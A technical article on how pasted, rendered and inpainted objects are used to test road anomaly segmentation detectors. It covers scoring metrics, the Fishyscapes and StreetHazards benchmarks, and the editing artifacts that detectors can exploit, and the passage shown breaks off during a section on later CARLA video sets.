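# Synthetic and pasted anomalies as test data for road anomaly segmentation

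## The task, the scores and the reasons for using synthetic test images

Road anomaly segmentation means marking the pixels in a driving image that show something a vehicle's vision system never learned to recognise, such as a sofa in the lane, a cow or a lost pallet. Researchers compare detectors on test images. In many of these images, the unknown object was pasted into a photograph, rendered in a simulator or produced by a generative model.

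Road debris is a common hazard. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2004 figure of 25,000 crashes a year from debris in the United States, and about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost hazardous cargo.

### A fixed list of classes

A semantic segmentation network assigns every pixel to one class from a list fixed before training. For street scenes the usual list comes from Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, defined 30 classes, dropped those that were too rare, and kept 19 for evaluation. Annotators labelled regions they could not identify as *void*, and void pixels are excluded from both training and scoring. *SAFe* (2026), which presents a recent detector, still uses the 19 classes.

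None of the 19 classes means "something else". The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The network therefore assigns even an unknown object to one of the 19 classes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a state-of-the-art network labelled as a person with high confidence. A car might still brake for a person, but labelling the object as "road" would be worse, because the software that plans the car's path would treat those pixels as free to drive on.

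An anomaly is an object that belongs to none of the classes the segmentation model was trained on. An object from a known class does not become an anomaly because it looks strange or is in a strange place. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that a car in a novel colour is still a car. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, give the example of a fallen tree across the road, which they would call an obstacle because vegetation is a known class. The definition is less clear for objects such as rickshaws, which could be considered a kind of car, and for void regions, which appear in the training images without a usable label. Chan and colleagues leave ambiguous pixels out of the score.

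### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each pixel an anomaly score, and a higher score means the pixel is more likely to be unknown. The user picks a threshold and flags every pixel that scores at or above it. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flagged.

Take an image of ten pixels, two of them anomalous, and sort the pixels by score:

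| Rank | Anomaly score | Anomalous? | Precision if the threshold is here | Recall | Normal pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 | 0.90 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 | 1 of 8 |
| 3 | 0.80 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 | 1 of 8 |
| 4 | 0.60 | no | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 | 2 of 8 |
| 5 | 0.50 | no | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/2 | 3 of 8 |
| 6 | 0.40 | no | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/2 | 4 of 8 |
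| 7 | 0.30 | no | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/2 | 5 of 8 |
| 8 | 0.20 | no | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/2 | 6 of 8 |
| 9 | 0.10 | no | 2/9 = 0.22 | 2/2 | 7 of 8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | no | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/2 | 8 of 8 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is calculated by multiplying the precision at each rank where recall rises by the size of the rise, then adding the results. For example, if an image has two anomalous pixels and they rank first and third, recall rises by a half at each of those ranks, so AP = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.83. Papers usually print this value as 83, and some call the metric AUPR or AuPRC.

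FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, so lower is better. With only two anomalous pixels, the detector must catch both. It does so by rank 3, having also flagged one of the eight normal pixels, which gives an FPR95 of 12.5%.

Prevalence is the fraction of evaluated pixels that are anomalous, here 0.20. It equals the precision in the last row, where the detector flags every pixel. It is also the expected AP for random scores, because a random selection of pixels has, on average, the same fraction of anomalies as the full set. Blum and colleagues' random-guessing baseline scored an AP of 0.3 on their photographed test set and 2.5 on their pasted one, with an FPR95 of 95 on both. An AP of 10 is therefore a much better result on the photographed set than on the pasted one.

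AP and FPR95 can put the same detectors in opposite orders, so any ranking on a test set is a ranking by one score or the other. If one detector ranks the two anomalous pixels first and sixth, its AP is 0.67 and its FPR95 is 50%. A second detector that ranks them third and fourth has a worse AP, 0.42, but a better FPR95, 25%. Real detectors can show the same disagreement. On the photographed set of Blum and colleagues, a Dirichlet network (explained below) had the highest AP of all the methods, 34.3, but an FPR95 of 47.4. Of the other methods for which they could compute FPR95, only random guessing did worse.

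Papers also differ in how they calculate scores. Chan and colleagues define precision and recall over all the pixels of a dataset together, while *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) computes the scores for each image and averages them to save memory, so AP values from the two papers are not directly comparable. Because the scores are based on pixels, large objects dominate them. In one of Chan and colleagues' datasets, the anomalies take up between 0.5% and 40% of the image, so the largest counts as much as eighty of the smallest. Chan and colleagues added scores that count the objects found, regardless of size, but nearly every paper still reports AP and FPR95.

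### Families of detectors

The detectors that need the least computation use the output that the segmentation network already produces. Softmax confidence flags a pixel when the probability of its most likely class is low. Maximum logit, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed as a new baseline, uses the largest raw logit instead. They reasoned that when two known classes look alike, they can split the probability between them, which lowers the softmax confidence but not the largest logit.

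Dropout-based methods run the same image through the network several times, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and use the disagreement between the runs as the score. A Dirichlet network predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities for each pixel. It is trained to make that distribution sharp for known objects and flat for unknown ones. This training needs pixels to stand in for unknown objects, and Blum and colleagues used the void pixels of Cityscapes.

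Embedding density methods use the network's intermediate features (the embedding) instead of its class output. They fit a second model to the features of normal training images and flag pixels whose features are improbable under that model. Image resynthesis methods use a generative model to redraw the scene from the predicted labels, then compare the result with the photograph to find differences. If the network labels a tiger as a person, for example, the redrawn region should look different from the tiger in the photograph.

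Outlier exposure is a training method compatible with several of these scores. The detector is trained on example objects labelled as unknown, usually pasted into normal training images, in the hope that it will generalise to other kinds of unknown objects.

### Photographed test sets

Four sets of photographed anomalies recur in comparisons with synthetic ones.

| Test set | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
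| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Small obstacles that Pinggera and colleagues laid out on German streets; Blum and colleagues relabelled a selection | 100 public and 275 hidden images |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web with animals, unknown vehicles and other anomalies anywhere in the scene | 100 images, 26 kinds of anomaly |
| RoadObstacle21 | Objects on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, in Germany and Switzerland | 327 images, 31 kinds of obstacle |
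| BDD-Anomaly | American driving photographs that contain motorcycles, trains or bicycles | 810 images, 3 classes |

Unlike the other datasets, BDD-Anomaly was made by re-splitting an existing one. Hendrycks and colleagues moved every image containing any of the three classes out of the training data, which made those classes unknown to any model trained on the rest. This gives a large set of photographs without staging any scenes. But bicycles are ordinary objects in traffic, and *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) calls such anomalies hypothetical.

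### Why test on synthetic images at all

The sets in the table are small mainly because true anomalies seldom turn up in ordinary driving, so someone has to choose the objects and put them on the road by hand. Bogdoll and colleagues note that this rules out the anomalies that would create a dangerous situation. Pinggera and colleagues placed 37 types of obstacle in 13 street settings and filmed 112 sequences. Their images show small residential streets, industrial areas and big parking lots, unlike the dense inner-city traffic of Cityscapes. Safe places to put obstacles tend to be quiet, so the staged photographs differ from the training images in their background as well as in the object.

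Labelling real images also takes a long time. Detailed pixel annotation for Cityscapes took more than an hour and a half per image, including quality control, or over 7,500 hours for its 5,000 finely labelled images. Even then, when Cordts and colleagues had 30 images annotated twice, the two versions matched on 96% of pixels. Labelling a pasted or rendered object takes almost no extra work, because the software that places the object can also record which pixels it covers. This allows synthetic sets to be larger than photographed ones. *ClimaOoD* (2025) offers more than 10,000 synthetic images with masks, in six driving scenarios and various kinds of weather.

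Synthetic images also help limit overfitting to the benchmark. Blum and colleagues argue that if the normal images A and the anomalous objects B are both public, a detector can score highly by learning only to separate A from B, whereas a detector used on a road must separate A from everything else. They therefore hid most of the test images and built a new test set every three months with new objects from the web. Nobody could stage, photograph and label new street scenes at that pace. On its own, though, this seems the weakest argument for synthetic images, because Chan and colleagues get much of the same protection for photographs by keeping the labels private and scoring submissions on their own server. They concede that people can still end up designing methods around a benchmark they cannot see.

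### Paste, render or inpaint

Synthetic anomalies are created by pasting, rendering or inpainting. Pasting means cutting an object out of one photograph and blending it into another, as in Fishyscapes Static, which uses Cityscapes photographs as the background. Rendering means placing a 3D model in a simulated town and drawing the object and its surroundings together, as in StreetHazards. Inpainting means using a generative image model to create the object. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) selects a patch of road or an existing object, then gives the image generator Stable Diffusion an enlarged crop around it and a text prompt for an unusual object. The result is then put back into the photograph.

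Fishyscapes describes the choice between rendering and blending as a trade-off. Rendering guarantees that the object stands somewhere physically possible and that its lighting matches the rest of the scene. Blending keeps a real street in the background and offers far more objects, because photographs of diverse objects are much easier to find than textured 3D models. Fishyscapes uses blending. Hendrycks and colleagues chose rendering for StreetHazards because they thought cut-and-paste images contain giveaway cues, such as hard edges, a wrong orientation or mismatched lighting, that "trivialize the task of anomaly segmentation". As a result, the road, houses and sky in StreetHazards are artificial too.

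Chan and colleagues restricted their benchmark to photographs, arguing that synthetic data does not represent what can happen in the real world. Bogdoll and colleagues make the milder claim that a detector that does well on synthetic images is not necessarily reliable on real ones. The Fishyscapes team had anticipated this concern and included photographs from Lost and Found partly to expose methods that detect the image editing but miss the anomaly.

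Recent results make this question more pressing because the best detectors have little room left to improve on some of the pasted tests. The detector in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) has an FPR95 of 2.3 on the validation images of Fishyscapes Static. On the photographed Lost and Found images, it raised AP from 46.0, the score of the method it builds on, to 69.5, which still leaves considerable room for improvement. An engineer choosing between detectors from synthetic results alone needs to know whether the one that scores best would also score best on photographed objects. If the two rankings differ, it matters whether the artificial images are the cause or the photographed set simply has different objects, streets and prevalence of anomalies.

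## Objects pasted into photographs: Fishyscapes Static and Fishyscapes Web

Fishyscapes includes two test sets made by pasting objects into photographs. Fishyscapes Static uses a fixed collection of objects, while each version of Fishyscapes Web has new objects from the internet. Traces of the pasting can reveal an object, and the benchmark's 2019 results suggest that some detectors relied on these traces.

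### Making Fishyscapes Static

The backgrounds are the 500 photographs in the Cityscapes validation set, which segmentation models normally do not train on. Blum and colleagues wanted to be sure that the pasted objects were not already in the scene, and the limited variety of these streets helps with that. They leave void pixels out of the score because those regions may already contain something close to an anomaly.

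The objects come from Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs in which annotators outlined the objects. Blum and colleagues cut along these outlines and used only the 12 classes that do not occur in Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. They discarded objects that were cut off by the edge of the photograph or too small to see.

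The software then gives each object a random size and position, avoiding only the visible part of the recording car. It places mammals more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. There are no other placement rules, so a sofa can appear in mid-air in front of a house. Blum and colleagues chose this approach to make every pixel about equally likely to be anomalous. If all the objects were on the road, a detector could improve its results just by giving road areas higher anomaly scores.

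Next, the software adjusts the object, for example its colour and blur, to resemble the output of the Cityscapes camera. Blum and colleagues took these steps from earlier work on inserting 3D models into street photographs, but left out the steps that need a 3D model. Software can use a 3D model to work out where the shadow falls and which side of the object the sun should light, but a flat cut-out lacks the information for this. A pasted cow therefore casts no shadow on the road and keeps the lighting from its original photograph.

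Blum and colleagues also add synthetic fog to some of the images. Cityscapes is public, so a dishonest entrant could find the original photograph and subtract it from the test image to reveal the object. Fog changes the background too, so the subtraction no longer isolates the object. However, they describe adding the fog to the in-distribution pixels. If the object itself stays clear, the mismatch is another sign of editing.

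The dataset has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images, with about 45 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion normal ones, so 2.4% of these pixels are anomalous. The average anomalous area per image equals a square about 210 pixels on a side, in an image 2,048 pixels wide. There are only 500 backgrounds, so each street appears about twice.

The public and hidden images have no objects in common. Blum and colleagues kept the public set small so that nobody could learn their way of sizing, placing and adjusting objects from it. They found that the two sets mostly ranked methods in the same order, but the scores can differ greatly. One version of their embedding density detector had an AP of 36.0 on the public images and 52.5 on the hidden ones. A paper that reports results on "Fishyscapes Static" therefore needs to specify which set it used.

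### Making Fishyscapes Web

For Fishyscapes Web, a script uses a changing list of keywords to search the internet for recently uploaded images with a transparent background, so the objects do not need to be cut out. It rejects images that are too small. The only manual step is removing unsuitable images, such as those with watermarks or decorative borders. Bogdoll and colleagues note that all of Web is withheld, so unlike Static, it has no public sample.

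Entrants submit a program instead of a file of predictions, so the Fishyscapes team can run an old detector on new objects. The team scores each method only on objects that were not online when its developers submitted it. The team reported results for versions from March, June and September 2019 and from January and October 2020, so the gaps between versions soon grew longer than the planned three months.

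Pictures from the web vary much more in colour than those in Pascal VOC, and so they need more processing. Several of the steps date only from June 2019:

| Step | March 2019 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Soften the border of the object | yes | yes |
| Move the object's brightness towards that of the pixels it covers | yes | yes |
| Adjust the object's colours | an earlier method | shift them towards the colour distribution of the street photograph |
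| Add colour noise | yes | yes |
| Add radial motion blur, as from a car driving forward | no | yes |
| Add depth blur, according to the object's position in the image | no | yes |
| Add glow, as in an overexposed photograph | no | yes |

Softening the border is a simple form of alpha blending. Each pixel of the new image is α × object + (1 − α) × background, where α is 1 inside the object and 0 outside it. With a hard cut, α jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring pixels, whereas with a soft border it falls gradually, so the pixels along the border mix object and street.

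### An earlier set: WD-Pascal

A similar test, WD-Pascal, predates Fishyscapes. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) use it in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, taking it from their own earlier work. It pastes animals from Pascal at random positions into the validation images of WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes. Each animal covers at least 1% of the image. Bevandić and colleagues average the results of 50 runs because a single random arrangement could be unusually easy or hard.

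Bevandić and colleagues wanted objects from a different kind of photograph because classes held back from a driving dataset, as in BDD-Anomaly, often resemble classes that the model did learn. For example, a train looks like a bus, and a rickshaw looks like a motorcycle or a car. An animal from Pascal is clearly unknown to a model trained on Cityscapes classes. But it also comes from a different camera, under different light, and a detector might respond to that difference instead of to the animal.

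### Giveaway cues

A giveaway cue is a trace of how the image was made that reveals the inserted object and would be absent in reality. Such cues matter because the anomalous pixels in a pasted test set are also the edited ones. *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes*, from the Python library pytorch-ood, shows that the download for the public Static images contains only the difference between each edited image and the original photograph. The library adds this difference to the Cityscapes image and labels every pixel where it is not zero as anomalous. A method that detected exactly the edited pixels would therefore get a perfect score on these images without recognising any objects.

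Neural networks can pick up very faint traces. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) describes object detectors trained on images with pasted objects. The artifacts along the borders looked subtle, yet the detectors performed poorly when training images contained them. The remedy was to produce the same scene several times, with the same objects in the same places, and vary only the blending. The border then no longer helped the network to find the object during training, and performance improved by 8 AP points over pasting without blending. (AP here measures the detection of whole objects, so the figure is not comparable with the pixel scores in this field.)

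It can also be hard to hide the border of a pasted object without changing the object. *FLASH* (2026) compares alpha blending with Poisson blending for pasting defects into images of industrial products. Poisson blending keeps the differences between the object's neighbouring pixels but recalculates the pixel values to fit the surroundings at the border. Alpha blending can leave a visible border, but Poisson blending can make a small defect fade, so the method uses alpha blending for small defects and Poisson blending for larger ones. Stronger blending could likewise make small objects on a road less visible.

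Edges are only one of several kinds of cue:

| Cue | How it arises in a pasted image | What Fishyscapes does about it | Can a photographed anomaly have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | The cut is too sharp or includes a rim of the old background | Softens the border | No |
| Noise and sharpness | The object comes from another camera, with different grain, focus and compression | Adds noise and blur | Hardly, since one camera takes the whole picture |
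| Colour | The other camera and its settings reproduce colours differently | Adjusts brightness and colours | Partly, since an object can have a rare colour |
| Lighting | Light falls from the wrong side and there is no shadow | Nothing | No |
| Orientation | The photographer stood higher, lower or closer than the car's camera | Nothing | Partly, since objects can lie at odd angles, but the perspective is right |
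| Scale | The software picks a random size | Nothing | Rarely, for example a giant inflatable toy |
| Place | The software picks a random position | Makes some classes likelier in the upper or lower half | Partly, since a sofa in a lane is out of place but does not float |

The first four rows mostly concern how the image was made, and the last three concern the context. However, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) counts unnatural orientation, along with lighting, as a cue that an object was pasted in. *A Survey on Industrial Anomaly Synthesis* (2025) similarly distinguishes blending artifacts from semantic mismatch, in which an inserted object looks plausible by itself but does not fit its surroundings.

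The distinction matters because a detector on a real road can legitimately use context. Anomalies are often in places where they do not belong, so a sofa's position in a lane can be part of the reason to flag it. But real sofas do not hang in the air, and a detector that needs this clue will miss a sofa standing on the road. Better blending would clean up the pasted sofa's edges but leave it hanging in the air. More realistic placement would fix that, but it would bring back the problem Blum and colleagues wanted to avoid, in which a detector learns where the objects usually are.

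### The change of blending in June 2019

The improved blending of June 2019 provides the best evidence that detectors used giveaway cues. The detector with the largest drop was one that Blum and colleagues had developed themselves. It is an embedding density method with a separate probability model for each of several layers of the segmentation network. Given the features of a new pixel, each model produces a negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable features. Since typical values differ between layers, they subtract each layer's average over the training data:

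score at layer *l* = negative log-likelihood at layer *l* − average negative log-likelihood of the training features at layer *l*

The "minimum over layers" variant uses the lowest of these scores, so a pixel gets a high anomaly score only if its features are improbable at every layer. Another variant uses a weighted average, with weights fitted to a small set of images that contain anomalies. The related but simpler nearest-neighbour method compares the new features with the most similar ones from training.

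The void classifier treats the void pixels of Cityscapes as an extra class during training and uses the score of that class as the anomaly score. These pixels all come from ordinary photographs, so its training data contains no pasted objects.

The AP of each method on the two versions of Web was as follows:

| Method | March 2019 | June 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density, minimum over layers | 78.9 | 41.9 | −37.0 |
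| Embedding density, weighted layers | 73.2 | 40.4 | −32.8 |
| Embedding density, single layer | 61.2 | 30.4 | −30.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, density | 50.4 | 36.5 | −13.9 |
| Nearest neighbours, relative to the predicted class | 20.4 | 16.1 | −4.3 |
| Softmax confidence | 17.7 | 17.8 | +0.1 |
| Softmax entropy | 23.6 | 23.8 | +0.2 |
| Dropout | 52.1 | 54.7 | +2.6 |
| Void classifier | 52.9 | 56.8 | +3.9 |
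| Softmax entropy, trained on void pixels | 33.8 | 43.9 | +10.1 |
| Dirichlet network | 27.7 | 43.6 | +15.9 |

The minimum-over-layers detector fell from first place to fifth, and the void classifier took the lead. The minimum-over-layers detector's FPR95 also rose from 9.3 to 47.1, while the void classifier's rose only from 13.3 to 14.7.

The objects also changed between March and June, so this was not a controlled experiment. All five methods based on embeddings got worse, and none of the other six did. If the June objects had simply been harder, the other six should have lost points too. The new objects may have been difficult for embedding methods in particular, but the blending seems a much likelier cause. These methods flag any feature that is improbable in a normal Cityscapes photograph, and foreign noise or an unnaturally sharp patch could produce such a feature whatever the object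 is.

In 2019, Blum and colleagues cautiously concluded that embedding methods are sensitive to visual appearance. By 2021, the Fishyscapes team had more versions of Fishyscapes Web to compare, and stated directly that these methods had been detecting blending artifacts in March 2019.

Some of the 37 points may not have come from artifacts. Matching an object's colours to the street and blurring it also makes the object less conspicuous. A bright orange toy on a grey road would stand out in a real photograph too, and a detector would be right to react to its colour. The June processing may have removed some of this legitimate evidence along with the artifacts. Several steps changed at once, so we can't tell from the scores which mattered most. A cleaner experiment would paste the same objects in the same places with both kinds of blending, as *Cut, Paste and Learn* did for training images.

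### Pasting known objects as a control

In January 2020 the Fishyscapes team added a control to Web. They cut out cars, people, trucks, buses, trains and bikes from the Cityscapes training images, and removed by hand any that were partly hidden. For each test image, the software now chooses at random whether to paste an anomaly or one of these known objects.

The pixels of a pasted car count as normal, so a detector that responds to the pasting will raise false alarms on them. Suppose a detector finds every pasted pixel but cannot distinguish an anomaly such as a cow from a car. Without the pasted cars as a control, its AP would be 100. If the pasted cars cover as many pixels as the pasted anomalies, only half of the pixels it flags are anomalous, and its AP falls to about 50.

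The control also makes anomalies rarer, which lowers the AP of every detector. If half the images contain a known object instead of an anomaly, the number of anomalous pixels roughly halves. Assuming the same number of false alarms, a threshold that gave 50% precision then gives about 33%. A drop in AP is therefore a sign of paste detection only if it is larger than the drop for other methods.

The team found no such effect on the embedding methods when they introduced the control, and concluded that the blending of June 2019 appeared to have fixed the problem. Later scores fit this conclusion. The October 2020 results in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) include four methods from the 2019 comparison:

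| Method | AP, June 2019 | AP, October 2020 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | 41.9 | 29.2 | 30% |
| Softmax entropy | 23.8 | 16.6 | 30% |
| Dirichlet network | 43.6 | 30.0 | 31% |
| Dropout | 54.7 | 35.8 | 35% |

The embedding density entry is apparently the minimum-over-layers variant. All four lost about a third of their AP, roughly what rarer anomalies alone would cause. The objects had changed again by then, so the match may be partly coincidence, but there is no sign that embedding density lost more than the others.

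The control is incomplete, however, because the known objects do not go through two of the steps applied to the anomalies, random placement and colour matching to the street. They also come from the same camera as the background, whereas the anomalies come from many sources on the web. A detector could therefore ignore every pasted car and still find the anomalies by their different grain, adjusted colours or position in mid-air. The control can only rule out reliance on traces that both kinds of object share, such as the softened border and added blur. It was also introduced after the blending had improved. Running it with the March 2019 blending would have shown whether it identifies a detector that relies on artifacts.

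### Which blending the hidden Static test uses

The team also applied its blending improvements to the public Static images, so that entrants could check their effect. pytorch-ood lists three versions of these images: 1.0.0 ("not blended"), 2.0.0 ("slightly blended") and 3.0.0 ("well blended"), the default. Two papers that report results on the public Static images may therefore have used different pictures. Running a detector on all three versions would show how much its score depends on the blending, provided that the objects and their positions stayed the same.

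The blending version used for the 1,000 hidden images has to be inferred from the scores. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has a table dated December 2021 on its page *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection on Fishyscapes FS Static*. Four methods in the table also appear in the 2019 results of Blum and colleagues, with the same AP and FPR95. Embedding density, for example, has an AP of 62.1 and an FPR95 of 17.4 in both, and the void classifier has 45.0 and 19.4. New blending would almost certainly have changed at least some of these eight numbers, so unless the later table repeats old scores, the hidden test still uses the 2019 blending.

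The scores also weakly suggest that this blending resembles the March version of Web more than the June version. In the 2019 results, embedding density had the highest AP on the hidden Static images, 62.1, ahead of dropout at 48.7 and the void classifier at 45.0. (Two methods not in that comparison score higher in Wizwand's table, at 96.8 and 72.6.) On Web, embedding density led dropout and the void classifier in March and trailed them in June. Static has different objects, so this is only weak evidence that the hidden images contain some of the same artifacts as Web in March 2019. Embedding density's lead over those two methods on Static may therefore be partly due to the pasting.

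## Objects rendered in a simulator: StreetHazards and later CARLA test sets

A rendered anomaly has no cut-out border, and the same virtual sun lights it and the street. Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards with rendered anomalies, partly in response to Fishyscapes. Later rendered datasets improved the graphics, added video and laser scans, and put the objects in the car's path, but few came with a matching test on photographs.

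### The case against pasting, and the reply

Hendrycks and colleagues objected that pasted objects stand out for reasons unrelated to being unknown. They estimated by eye the direction of the light on different parts of a Fishyscapes image, marked it with arrows, and found that the light on the pasted object did not match its surroundings. They also mentioned hard edges, wrong orientation and inconsistent chromatic aberration (the colour fringes a lens produces). Forensic software already uses such inconsistencies to expose doctored photographs, and an anomaly detector could use them to find pasted objects.

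They therefore expected rendered objects to be much harder to detect. However, they did not run the same detectors on pasted and rendered versions of the same objects, so their main evidence is the example images. The Fishyscapes results only partly support the objection, because better blending lowered scores for no methods except the embedding ones, and even the best detector of 2019 was far from perfect on the hidden Static images.

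The Fishyscapes team maintained that textured 3D models are scarce, which matters for a benchmark that needs new objects every few months. They also noted that the benchmark containing StreetHazards does no open-world testing, because its objects are fixed and public and developers can tune a method to them. They conceded that people still debated whether rendering or modern blending looks more like a photograph.

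The supply of 3D models may be less of a problem now. *SynthDrive* (2025) describes an automated system that finds or generates 3D objects for driving scenes and has collected more than 2,000 of them, including bulldozers and water barriers. Still, none of the later rendered test sets described below has as many different objects as StreetHazards, which has 250.

### Making StreetHazards

StreetHazards uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. Hendrycks and colleagues spent several months customising both so they could add foreign objects to a scene and have the engine draw them properly.

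They then divided six of CARLA's virtual towns between training and testing:

| Part | Towns | Images | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 5,125 | No |
| Validation | 1 | 1,031 | No |
| Test | 2 | 1,500 | Yes |

StreetHazards uses 250 object models in its test towns, taken from two outside collections, the Digimation Model Bank Library and ShapeNetSem. It excludes objects that the simulator already contained, such as trees and playground equipment. The engine rendered each scene with the object in it, adjusting the light to the weather and time of day.

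The segmentation model learns 12 classes: road, sidewalk, street lines, vehicle, pedestrian, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic signs, vegetation and background. The anomaly class appears only in the test set. The background class is awkward because it covers everything that fits none of the others, which arguably includes unknown objects. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the background probability as an anomaly score, but it worked less well than softmax confidence.

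### Novelty inside a simulated world

Fishyscapes uses photographed streets for both training (on Cityscapes) and testing, while StreetHazards uses simulated streets for both. A high score on StreetHazards shows that a detector can find objects that were missing from the simulated streets used in training, but not whether it would work on photographs.

Training on renderings makes the test fairer in one respect, because the model has already seen CARLA's rendering style. A detector trained only on Cityscapes might flag ordinary road in CARLA because of how it was drawn. The test towns are new to the CARLA-trained model, but a 2023 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues describes CARLA's towns as slight variations on the same theme. The normal parts of the test are probably more familiar to that model than a new city would be to a model in a real car.

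### Whales, fire trucks and misplaced objects

The objects in StreetHazards range from sofas, refrigerators and dogs to whales, dinosaurs, pirate ships and a lunar module. A whale is certainly unknown to a model trained on the 12 classes, so it counts as an anomaly, but detecting one is little evidence that the model can detect the hazards a car is likely to encounter.

The vehicles are a more serious problem. The list includes motorcycles, fire trucks, tractors, dump trucks and trailers, but "vehicle" is a training class, so a fire truck does not meet the definition of an anomaly. If the segmentation model confidently labels it as a vehicle, the label is correct, but a detector that relies on this confidence loses points for missing an anomaly. A model that generalises well to new kinds of vehicle could therefore score worse than one that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how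 many of the 250 object models are vehicles, so the size of this effect is unknown.

They concede that the objects may not be their natural size or appear where they naturally would. For example, the list includes pens, which at their real size would cover only a few pixels at normal driving distances.

*Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) criticises the placement in particular, noting that most of the objects are in the background or where a car cannot drive. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism. The 2023 survey does too, but adds that oddly sized objects do appear in odd places on real streets, for instance on billboards.

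Rendering thus removes the cues from an inserted object's edges and lighting, but a detector can still benefit from the object's wrong scale or position. A simulator could easily remove these cues too, since it stores the size of every object and the location of every road.

### Traces that rendering can leave

In StreetHazards, the inserted models and the surrounding streets come from different sources, so they may differ in how detailed they are. A coarse mesh (the small flat surfaces that make up a 3D model) has visible corners where a real object would be curved, and a low-resolution texture looks blurred from close up. The engine can light such a model correctly but cannot supply the missing detail, so a detector might respond to the quality of the model.

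*SynthDrive* compares renders of the same mesh made with and without a step that combines textures. The object was clear and sharp-edged with the step, but blurry without it. If a test set placed blurry objects in sharp streets, a model could detect them by their blur, much as it could detect a pasted cut-out by its mismatched sharpness.

Correct lighting also depends on rendering everything in the same engine. *R3D2* (2025) deals with 3D objects inserted into streets reconstructed from real recordings. The objects keep a stable quality when rotated but do not look realistic in the scene, so a generative model adds effects such as missing shadows or the reflection of the sun. StreetHazards avoids this problem because CARLA renders the street as well as the objects.

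Hendrycks and colleagues report no test for leftover rendering cues. One could test for them by importing ordinary cars from the same outside collections and counting their pixels as normal, as Fishyscapes does with pasted known objects. If a detector flagged the imported cars much more often than CARLA's own cars, it would probably be responding to where the 3D models came from. The imported cars would need to be familiar types, since novelty could also explain the difference.

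*SENSE-VAD* (2026), a video test set for unusual behaviour, uses a similar control. Each anomalous clip has a normal counterpart in the same simulated scene. The normal clips include a child walking calmly beside a guardian and a dog on a leash beside its owner. The paired clips are meant to differ only in the social cue, so a detector that reacts simply to the presence of a rendered child or dog will raise false alarms on the normal clips.

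### Later rendered sets

At least five more rendered sets with unknown objects appeared between 2022 and 2025. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) focused on weather, while CARLA-WildLife, by Maag and colleagues, is a video set. *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger video set. *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024) added lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as did CARLA-OOD, the set from *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

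| Test set | Unknown objects | Size | What it added | Training images for the segmentation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUAD | 9 classes | 4,641 test images with unknown objects | Weather of graded severity, simulated camera sensor | Rendered |
| CARLA-WildLife | 18 types | 1,210 frames | Video, objects on the road ahead, a photographed counterpart | Photographed |
| Tian and colleagues | 21 types | 120,000 frames | 60 frames per second, three visual styles | Rendered |
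| AnoVox | 178 objects | 245,600 frames, including normal ones | Lidar, a formal definition of normality | Rendered |
| CARLA-OOD | 34 objects | 245 pairs of image and lidar scan | Varied scenes and weather for methods that combine both sensors | Rendered |

MUAD's renderer, which is not CARLA, simulates the physics of light, including how the camera sensor converts photons into electrons and then into a digital image. Franchi and colleagues could also set the intensity of fog, rain and snow, which is hardly possible with photographs. With one common segmentation network, the AP of softmax confidence fell from about 26 in normal weather to 12 in moderate and 11 in severe weather, while the false-positive rate rose from 39% to 67% and then 75%. The three groups contain different images, so weather may not explain the whole change. These scores come from models trained and tested on MUAD's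 renderings. As in BDD-Anomaly, the unknown classes include trains, motorcycles and bicycles, which are ordinary traffic.

#### The same scenes in three styles

Tian and colleagues chose simulation because putting objects on busy roads would endanger drivers, and labelling every frame of a video by hand would cost too much. Their modified version of CARLA places an object 10 to 50 metres in front of the car. The high frame rate lets them compare a detector's output with the scene at the moment the detector finishes, so a slow detector scores lower because the car has moved in the meantime.

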